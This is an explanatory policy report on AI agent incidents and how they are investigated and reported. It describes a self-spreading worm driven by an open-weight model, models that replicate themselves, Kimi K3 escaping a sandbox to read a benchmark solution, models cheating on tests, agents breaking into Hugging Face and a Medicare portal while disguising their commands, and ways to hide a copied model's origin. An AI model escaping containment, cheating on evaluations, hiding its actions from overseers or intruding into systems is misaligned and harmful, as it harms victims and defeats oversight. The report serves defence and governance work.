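A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploited stopped them. The Toronto worm uses an open-weight model that can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) to examine each machine and devise an attack for it. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs another copy of the model there. On weaker devices, it sends its queries to a copy elsewhere on the network. It never uses a commercial AI service, so no AI company can cut off its access.

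The test network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies. The researchers ran 15 seven-day experiments and did not steer the worm. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% for the first figure, apparently dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified instead of the 33 machines. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended, because it could read the published advisories.

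The researchers planted the weaknesses themselves, so these percentages don't predict what would happen on a well-maintained network. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiments therefore don't show how quickly a defender would notice a real one, and a criminal's version would probably be harder to detect. The paper was still under peer review when they released it as a preprint.

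*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model on it. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6–19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying Qwen's weights because Claude's own weights stay with Anthropic. An incident could therefore begin with a closed model whose developer can read every step, and continue with a copy of an open-weight model that the developer can't see.

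The people defending the affected network are then the most likely to notice. Looking for connections to well-known AI services won't help them, but a model's size makes it hard to hide. At two bytes per parameter, the 27 billion parameters of the smaller Qwen model take up 54 GB, and a version compressed to half a byte per parameter still takes 13.5 GB. A file of that size arriving on a machine overnight would be worth an alert, as would a printer that kept contacting a server with a GPU. Many companies run local models for good reasons, so defenders also need a list of the machines that are supposed to have one.

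### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger from such attacks depends partly on how capable the downloadable models are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again. Epoch AI also found that the gap in general capability averaged four months from January to May 2026.

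A direct comparison of models helps show what the gap means. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact average scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

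| Test | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model could run any code it liked on the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Another test simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed this attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the target.

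The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models have safeguards, while Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own. The practical difference for a criminal choosing between the models is therefore smaller than in the table.

What a model can do also depends on its scaffold. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, argues that cheaper open models with sophisticated scaffolds can match frontier models, and that many models could have carried out the Hugging Face attack. The Toronto study partly supports the claim about scaffolds, because its scaffold made up for much of the technical knowledge that a small model lacks. The claim about Hugging Face is harder to accept because the strongest open-weight model of that month couldn't complete any ExploitBench tasks, though a better scaffold might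 have raised its score.

If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, they will match the closed models of July 2026 in January or February 2027. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare". Organisations that would currently rely on a developer's logs have about six to seven months to set up their own.

### Recognising a modified copy

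After an incident, investigators may recover the model, for example from a machine that a worm took over. If the model is unmodified, they can identify it by comparing the file's hash with those of published models. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does converting the weights to a smaller format.

Investigators can then compare the weights themselves, since light fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. Suppose three weights in a published model are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80, and the same weights in the recovered model are 0.52, −0.21 and 0.79. The average difference is about 0.013. An unrelated model with −0.30, 0.70 and 0.10 in those places would differ from the published model by an average of 0.8. A real comparison covers billions of weights, so a match this close would be very unlikely by chance.

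Heavier fine-tuning weakens the match between the two models' weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves. Investigators can try to undo this by searching for the order that makes the two models match best.

Sometimes investigators can only question the model, for instance because it runs behind a website. A developer can prepare for this by training the model to give set answers to secret questions, which is one form of model fingerprinting. Suppose there are 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the set answer to each. The table shows how often investigators would declare a match if they required at least three or five set answers, assuming the answers are independent.

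| Model tested | Chance of each set answer | Match at three or more | Match at five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | 30% | 96% | 76% |
| Heavily fine-tuned copy | 10% | 32% | 4% |

The chances of each set answer are invented, and a developer would have to measure them on copies that people had fine-tuned in practice. But any test of this kind has to trade false matches against missed copies. If investigators required three set answers and tested 200,000 unrelated models, roughly the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, they would get about 200 false matches. Requiring five would almost eliminate false matches but miss nearly every heavily fine-tuned copy.

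Investigators can also compare two models' answers to ordinary questions, which needs no preparation by the developer. However, a model trained on another model's answers may give similar answers without containing any of its weights.

Most victims can't use any of these methods, because they have neither the weights nor a way to query the model. Even a certain match identifies only the model, not the person who ran it. A match is more useful for fixing the problem, because the developer and the hosts learn which version has it.

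### Running the incident again

Open weights make one part of an investigation easier, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the incident on the same version of the model and examine its internal activity. The developer can't refuse permission or quietly replace that version with a newer one. Investigators of closed models depend on the developer for this access, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.

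A dispute about Kimi K3 is a good candidate for this sort of test. In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security reported that the model had escaped from a test environment. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's report. Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise in a sandbox that blocked most sites but allowed GitHub and sites that supply software packages. It probed the network, found that it could reach GitHub, copied the exercise's official files from there and read the solution. It did not attack anyone else's systems.

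Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), an AISI spokesperson called Frontier's claims inaccurate and said users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, accepted that the sandbox had a leak, but said Kimi K3's willingness to use it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other models have.

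Singer's conclusion is doubtful, because closed models have used similar openings to do far worse. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Frontier's own researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, The Standard reports in *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

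Other researchers can check this because Kimi K3's weights are public. They could repeat the exercise with GitHub available, with and without an explicit instruction not to use the internet, and then test a closed model in the same two ways. If Kimi K3 ignored the instruction much more often than the closed model, that would support Singer. If both models took the shortcut only when the instruction was absent, the network settings would be the better explanation.

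One run of each version wouldn't be enough. If a model cheats in 12.6% of runs, there is a 26% chance that ten runs will show no cheating, and it takes about 35 runs to bring that chance below 1%.

The researchers would also need Frontier's prompts, scaffold and network settings, which don't come with the weights. If they relied on the public record, they could ask the wrong organisation for these. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written summary, places the tests in the UK, apparently because the software came from there. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran the test independently, so the researchers would need to ask Frontier.

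A model may also behave differently if it recognises a rerun as a test. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. If the weights are public, investigators can at least look for signs of it in the model's internal activity without asking the developer for access.

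## Reporting incidents to authorities

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials after finding in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It isn't clear that any law required them to report this. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, but these mostly apply after deaths, injuries or very large losses, none of which the break-ins caused.

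### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

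Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, about any serious incident. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

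Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days. Companies can choose to sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. After the first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the root cause and the chain of events, so a company that deletes its traces after 30 days could struggle to write them.

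Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems, who report to national authorities.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger, to any appropriate authority | In force |
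| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Companies that signed | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
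| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

California and the EU set very different penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller frontier developer must therefore report incidents but can't be fined for failing to. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

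### The Hugging Face intrusion under the state laws

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four kinds of event the definition covers require actual harm: a person is hurt when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a person is hurt when a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion was far from meeting any of these three.

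Developers must also report a frontier model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their actions. The independent investigation published in August found that they had, at least in small ways, since some transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The incident therefore arguably meets most of the definition for reporting. The catastrophic-risk condition is harder to meet, because it involves harm on the scale of 50 deaths, and this break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI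 Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, reports that California's officials said the intrusion fell below the threshold.

The definition also creates a timing problem, because a company could easily reach the deadline without knowing whether it had anything to report. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and the 15-day deadline on 4 August. The public evidence that agents had disguised their commands appeared on 26 August, though OpenAI may have had it sooner. Arnold and Llerena object that such laws require a developer to already have the information a report is meant to produce, which seems right to me.

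### The intrusion under EU law

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but the intrusion is still a poor match. Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations would be easier to argue if the agents had taken Europeans' personal data. "Serious harm to property" might include the cost of cleaning up, but the Act does not specify how much harm is serious.

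The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice also counts them as serious incidents and gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI signed the Code, so it appears to have committed to reporting the intrusion, regardless of how a court would interpret the Act.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers testing. It excludes research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

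People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg the opposing argument in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the failure was one of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports them, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The lawyers' argument is also weaker for models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents.

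OpenAI has reported incidents that a narrow reading might not have required it to report. It reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office and later filed a report on DseWiki, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes. Posts on a nearly abandoned wiki fit Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident even less well than the intrusion did. The Commission would not say when it received the wiki report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson said that such reports have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

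### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By early December, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

News reports have blurred the difference between a request for information and formal proceedings. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said on 14 October that the EU was "investigating" both companies, and several outlets repeated the word. A request for information is a preliminary step, whereas formal proceedings would mean that the Commission had opened a case against a named company. The request is still binding, and the legal news site Mondaq explains that a provider of a general-purpose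 model can be fined for ignoring it or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require changes, and in serious cases restrict the model in the EU.

The office sent its first requests on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Bloomberg, the office approached the companies in October. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

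KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

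### The federal position in the United States

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that can still apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A break-in during testing can fall outside these rules if it exposes no personal data and doesn't matter to investors.

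Congress has several proposals before it, including a bill that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight before it leads to harm. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain kinds of imminent risk. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which is a reason to compare its definition of an incident closely with the ones it would replace.

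The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress, though with less legal force. In October 2026, its new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, learned that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. It then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the original account gave no means of checking compliance and no penalty. Because the task force's statement is neither a statute nor a regulation, a company that ignored it might lose the government's goodwill but would not have broken a reporting law.

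The details are still unsettled. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force had 120 days from 4 October, or until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was still designing the reporting process with the companies in November.

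The best definition for cases like Hugging Face appears in voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in mid-October. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly qualifies, as do the visa applications. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, would not, because the guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs through a prompt injection. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system.

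### The same intrusion by a small firm

Suppose an eight-person firm in San Francisco downloads an open-weight model, builds a scaffold around it, and tests whether it can find security flaws. The agent then escapes from its sandbox and does to Hugging Face exactly what OpenAI's agents did.

The firm would have no duty under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. It is less clear whether a firm that fine-tunes a very large model has a duty, since the statute adds the computing power used in the original training to that used in later modifications. A firm that only runs the model has no duty under SB 53 or under the New York and Illinois laws.

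Even if the company that trained the model is a frontier developer, the intrusion would not be reportable. The only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls. Here the agent got around the firm's controls. The original developer had no controls on the firm's machines, so the agent could not have deceived it about them. This category therefore hardly applies to open-weight models, even when the developer hears about the incident and the deception is blatant.

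Under the EU Act, the firm would become responsible as a model provider only if it had changed the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute, which almost no small firm could afford. Article 73 would not apply either, because a general tool for finding security flaws isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The original developer would have a duty to track and report serious incidents if its model carried systemic risk and was on the EU market. But the developer would first have to find out about the intrusion, and would then face the same argument over whether it was serious.

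Only the victim, Hugging Face, is likely to have a duty to report. If the agent exposed personal data, Hugging Face might have to notify people under state breach laws, and European regulators within 72 hours under EU data-protection law. If it exposed none, probably nobody would have to report to any authority. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident would fit the firm better than any of the statutes, since it refers to an agent's operator and not its developer, but following the guidance is voluntary.

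### Thresholds and the open-source exemption

Compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses by the number of training tokens, then by six operations. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical models, each trained on 30 trillion tokens.

| Parameters in use per token | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
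|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 600 billion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Compute is a poor guide to which agents can break into a server, although it is a fair guide to which companies can afford lawyers and monitoring staff. A model small enough for one company's spare hardware will usually be in the top row, but the model behind the Toronto worm needed only a single graphics processor, and the Qwen model that copied itself onto a test machine had 27 billion parameters.

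Revenue thresholds exempt small companies, but they can also exempt a well-funded developer that gives its models away and earns little. To address this, Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

The EU's open-source exemption doesn't affect the duty to report incidents under Article 55. That duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the exemption doesn't cover those models. For other open models, it relieves providers of some duties to document the model for regulators and customers, provided that the licence is free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. Whether a provider has the reporting duty therefore depends on the model's size, and the same rule applies to open and closed models.

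The developer of the large open model cannot fulfil this duty by reading logs, so it needs information from other people. The Code requires signatories to tell downstream deployers and users how to report incidents to them, and also points signatories to sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees and users, JURIST reports, and businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider.

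These channels cost little to run and would probably catch some incidents. But they work best when the person with the information knows which model was involved and has nothing to lose by reporting it. The San Francisco firm knows the model but has a great deal to lose, while Hugging Face would be happy to complain if it knew whom to complain to.

### Whether the proposed repairs would work

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Most of them respond to something that went wrong in 2026.

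| Recommendation | A gap it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May, more than six weeks before they took data from Hugging Face | Deciding which of many small failures count |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's break-ins all began in tests | Reports may reveal unreleased models |
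| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Outside investigators at OpenAI saw only what the company gave them | Cost, and access to confidential data |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Researchers had to infer who ran the agents on DseWiki | An escaped agent can drop its identifier |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The investigators had one transcript from before 6 July | Storage and users' privacy |
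| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Developers may fear that a report will be used against them | Protection may extend to negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | OpenAI and Anthropic had both left some test runs unmonitored | Rivals may learn trade secrets, or attackers new methods |

Requiring developers to report incidents from tests and internal use seems the easiest rule to justify. Developers run their most capable models in these settings first, often with fewer safeguards, and a break-in harms the victim whether or not the agent has been released.

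Near misses are harder to write reporting rules for because there are so many of them. If every attempt to cheat on a test counted, a developer whose model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the UK's AI Security Institute would have to file about 1,260 reports per 10,000 tests. Rules like this can lead to heavy reporting, as they have in banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and face penalties for missing one. The US Treasury received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 study of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, police and prosecutors followed up a median of about 4% of reports.

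To reduce the work of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a short notice at first and the full account after it has contained the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, perhaps in aggregated and anonymous form. But aggregated reports can hide problems from the public. For years the US Food and Drug Administration let some medical device manufacturers file summaries of device problems to a database that doctors and the public couldn't see. Journalists revealed in 2019 that more than a million reports had gone there since 2016, and the agency ended the programme. Summaries are fine for familiar failures such as cheating on a test, but an incident in which an agent reaches a stranger's server should get its own report.

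A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its January break-in because staff went back through old transcripts, and a company that never did so would have had nothing to report. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a shorter one would not have led Anthropic to find the break-in any sooner. Hospitals also miss incidents. In 2012, inspectors at the US health department found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, partly because staff did not recognise it as something to report. Rules on near misses would need to come with rules on monitoring and record-keeping, because otherwise the most careful developers will report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous.

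The fear of self-incrimination is reasonable, though the phrase is slightly misleading. Under US law, a company has no right to withhold records because they incriminate it, although its employees can refuse to testify against themselves. The practical worry, according to Hoefer, is that a prosecutor or plaintiff can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in the autumn to coordinate criminal and civil cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, since the Commission can still use the facts in the report.

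US aviation has a system for reporting near misses that has collected more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up after an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, after the same misunderstanding about when to descend, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. NASA took over running the system in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

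A similar arrangement could have protected OpenAI if it had reported the message board in May, without covering the intrusion in July. That limit seems about right. But anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots, because there are only a few frontier developers. A report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news.

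The US task force has proposed a looser approach. At a November meeting, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report, according to Bloomberg's account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences an AI attack overwhelms, which would help Hugging Face but not OpenAI. In either case, the relief will encourage reporting only if companies must report to get it.

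## Informing affected parties and the public

Reporting an incident to an authority doesn't by itself warn the organisation whose system the agent entered. Whoever finds the incident still has to decide whom else to tell, how soon to tell them, how certain to be before doing so, and what to publish. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made these decisions differently in 2026, and OpenAI has since conceded that it handled some of them badly.

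### Telling the affected party first

The affected party should normally hear first, but the message also has to reach someone who will act on it, as OpenAI learned in Australia.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research question about government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, and early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, Gibson (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files, but did not access individual patients' records.

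Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and they got to the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

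OpenAI was responsible for the four-week delay before the email, and Services Australia for much of the delay after it. The email's wording can't have helped, because OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use for a flaw that nobody had yet used, when its own agent had already used this one. A phone call to the agency's security team, followed by an email that reported the intrusion in its first line, would probably have worked much faster.

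People outside the affected organisation may also need an early warning. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, said that customers' safety should determine when each group is told, which may mean contacting a product's users before the public. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Agreeing a publication date in the first call would have prevented that worry, but such a date shouldn't delay warnings to other victims.

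### How soon to tell them

People who complain about slow disclosure often combine the time a developer takes to discover an incident with the time it then takes to tell anyone. For example, on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

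| Incident | From the agent's action to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Same day, though Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At least 29 days (12 August to 10 September) |
| False police tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days (28 September to 7 October) |

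A deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last nine days in Philadelphia. In the Medicare case, even a generous two-week deadline would have brought the warning forward to August.

The nine days in Philadelphia seem to have done no harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the police learned this only when they checked the site's records after Anthropic contacted them. A developer that ranks its notifications by severity has to guess how the incident affected the people it is notifying, so it should quickly send even those notifications that seem trivial.

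OpenAI has become faster at informing affected parties. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

### How certain to be

OpenAI said it was slow to disclose in Australia because it had wanted to complete its investigation first. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

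OpenAI's notice was late and still seems to have contained an error, which is what waiting is supposed to prevent. The email of 10 September said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The statement that Gibson quotes, published 18 days later, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used "credentials" in two senses. But anyone who relied on the email would have seen less reason to change passwords.

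"We found no evidence of X" can mean that somebody searched every record that would show X, or that nobody has searched yet. A notice should make clear which is meant and state when the next update will come. The safest advice in a first notice is to assume the agent took any credentials it could have reached.

A developer that waits to notify an affected party until it has answered every question itself may never do so, because some questions can be answered only by that party. For example, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and OpenAI could not tell how accessible the agency had meant that information to be.

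Disclosures should be most cautious about a model's motives. Anthropic wrote that, in the case of the false tip, Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that this view might change with further analysis (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This hedging is sensible, especially since the company had to withdraw some of its July claims about what its models believed.

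### Whether to tell the public

OpenAI knew that its agents had been posting on DseWiki, the little-used German wiki, and decided not to announce it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, OpenAI explained that it had long treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in research publications. It had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and announced it promptly, but it considered the wiki posts a research matter, similar to behaviour it had already described.

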